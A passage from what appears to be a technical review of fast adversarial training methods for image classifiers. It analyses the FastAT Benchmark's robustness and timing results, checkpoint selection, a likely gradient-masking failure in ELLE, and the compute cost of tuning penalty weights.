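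On this benchmark, CURE is less robust than FGSM-RS and also takes more computation. CURE needs 20 epochs at 12 units per image, or 240 units, on top of the ordinary training of the network it starts from. FGSM-RS starts from scratch and needs 30 epochs at 5 units per image, or 150 units. CURE's developers compared it with multi-step training, which was the standard until Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training could work.

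FGSM-RS can collapse, which CURE avoids by not training on attacked images. In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues, FGSM-RS kept 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18, but averaged 14.2% with an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.0% with a WideResNet.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different networks, training schedules and attacks. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove these differences. They reimplemented more than 20 fast training methods in one codebase and allowed no extra or generated training images. All methods use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, and train for 100 epochs with the same optimizer and learning rate schedule. Each result is an average over three seeds.

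The benchmark reports accuracy under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and the newer CR Attack, along with training time and peak memory. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy and training time in seconds. It includes LIET, a one-step method meant to prevent collapse by removing information about the label. Pan and Yao themselves helped develop LIET.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
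|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 2,072 | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 2,063 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 5,613 | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 2,943 | 21.21% | 2,935 | 18.81% | 19,270 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 3,092 | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 2,344 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
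| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 7,015 | 19.77% | 28,573 |

One-step training can save time at nearly equal robustness. LIET is within half a point of PGD training in robustness on all three datasets and takes between a third and two-fifths of the time. NuAT, which penalizes changes in the network's outputs, does about as well on CIFAR-10.

GradAlign doesn't do nearly as well. On CIFAR-10, it takes only a fifth less time than PGD training and is 2.5 points less robust. N-FGSM, which changes only the attack's noise and clipping, reaches almost the same accuracy in about a third of GradAlign's time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign takes 26% longer than PGD training and is still less robust.

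ELLE's extra time also grows with image size. It took 1.5 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 but 2.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels. The estimate above was 2.8 times. Small images probably leave part of the GPU idle, so ELLE's extra points add little time until the GPU is fully used. The small overhead that Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for larger images.

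PGD training has two rows in the benchmark, one with weight averaging and one without. Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging to every method, so the row with averaging is the fair comparison. Without averaging, PGD training has 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, lower than N-FGSM and GradAlign. Averaging raises its accuracy by 6.2 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods, and adds about 1% to the training time.

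The benchmark doesn't state how many attack steps its PGD training uses. That training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on CIFAR-10, compared with an estimated 4.6 times for ten steps. The benchmark also omits PGD-2, so it can't show whether a short multi-step attack would match the best one-step methods in the same time.

### One bad run and the choice of checkpoint

ELLE's average of 32.46% on CIFAR-10 is misleading because the standard deviation over the three runs is 25.27 points. Pan and Yao don't report the individual runs, but two near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures, and it is hard to find another plausible combination. If so, ELLE usually comes close to N-FGSM, and one run failed almost completely.

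The failure suggests gradient masking rather than an ordinary collapse. ELLE's accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. If the run that failed under AutoAttack was also the outlier under PGD, it still had about 47% accuracy under PGD-10 and about 37% under PGD-50, even though AutoAttack succeeded on nearly every example.

The benchmark may have included this network because of how it chose checkpoints. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. This works well against the usual collapse, in which PGD-10 accuracy drops to zero, but it can't detect a network that has learned to resist only PGD-10. Using a stronger attack on the held-out images might have selected an earlier, more robust checkpoint from the same run.

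In most other cases, checkpoint selection makes unstable methods look better than they are, because it saves a good checkpoint from a run that later collapses. With checkpoint selection and weight averaging, plain FGSM retained 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.0% on the same architecture in the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues. A penalty meant mainly to prevent collapse helps less when checkpoint selection already limits the damage, so the benchmark understates GradAlign's advantage for someone who trains to the end and keeps the final weights.

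However, anyone can use the same safeguard. Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 after every epoch would add roughly 9% to the arithmetic of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, while GradAlign adds 200%.

### The cost of finding a penalty weight

Reported training times cover only one successful run. Finding a penalty weight that works takes additional runs, which can easily cancel the saving. Two GradAlign runs take 30 units per image and epoch, more than the 23 for a single PGD-10 run. In the FastAT Benchmark's times for CIFAR-10, at most two ELLE runs or three N-FGSM runs fit within the time of one PGD run.

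Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the search for GradAlign's weight fairly short by tuning it only at 8/255 and 16/255 and interpolating on a logarithmic scale for the other radii, which gives 0.63 at 12/255 on CIFAR-10. None of the CIFAR-10 runs with these weights collapsed. But the weights don't transfer between datasets. The best weight at 8/255 was 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on SVHN. On ImageNet, they used 0.01 at both 2/255 and 4/255 after trying two values for each radius.

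Qin and colleagues don't say how many runs they used to tune LLR's two penalty weights. Five full runs of LLR on ImageNet would take 35 hours, about as long as the single adversarial training run in their comparison. They may have tuned the weights with shorter runs, which would take less time.

When Teymourian and colleagues searched for the best weight for ELLE, a weight of 4,000 came within about a point of the best accuracy under PGD-10 on both CIFAR-10 (44.3%) and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images (43.1%). They describe the best weights for the two datasets as mutually exclusive, but the problem is milder than that suggests, because someone who started with 4,000 would have had little reason to search further.

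Adversarial training also has settings to tune, and the dispute over PGD-2 shows how much they can matter. Ten-step training seems less sensitive to them. On PathMNIST, PGD-10 worked with its usual settings, while GradAlign failed at all five weights that Teymourian and colleagues tried. For the same number of epochs, the five GradAlign runs together take more than three times as much computation as one run of PGD-10.
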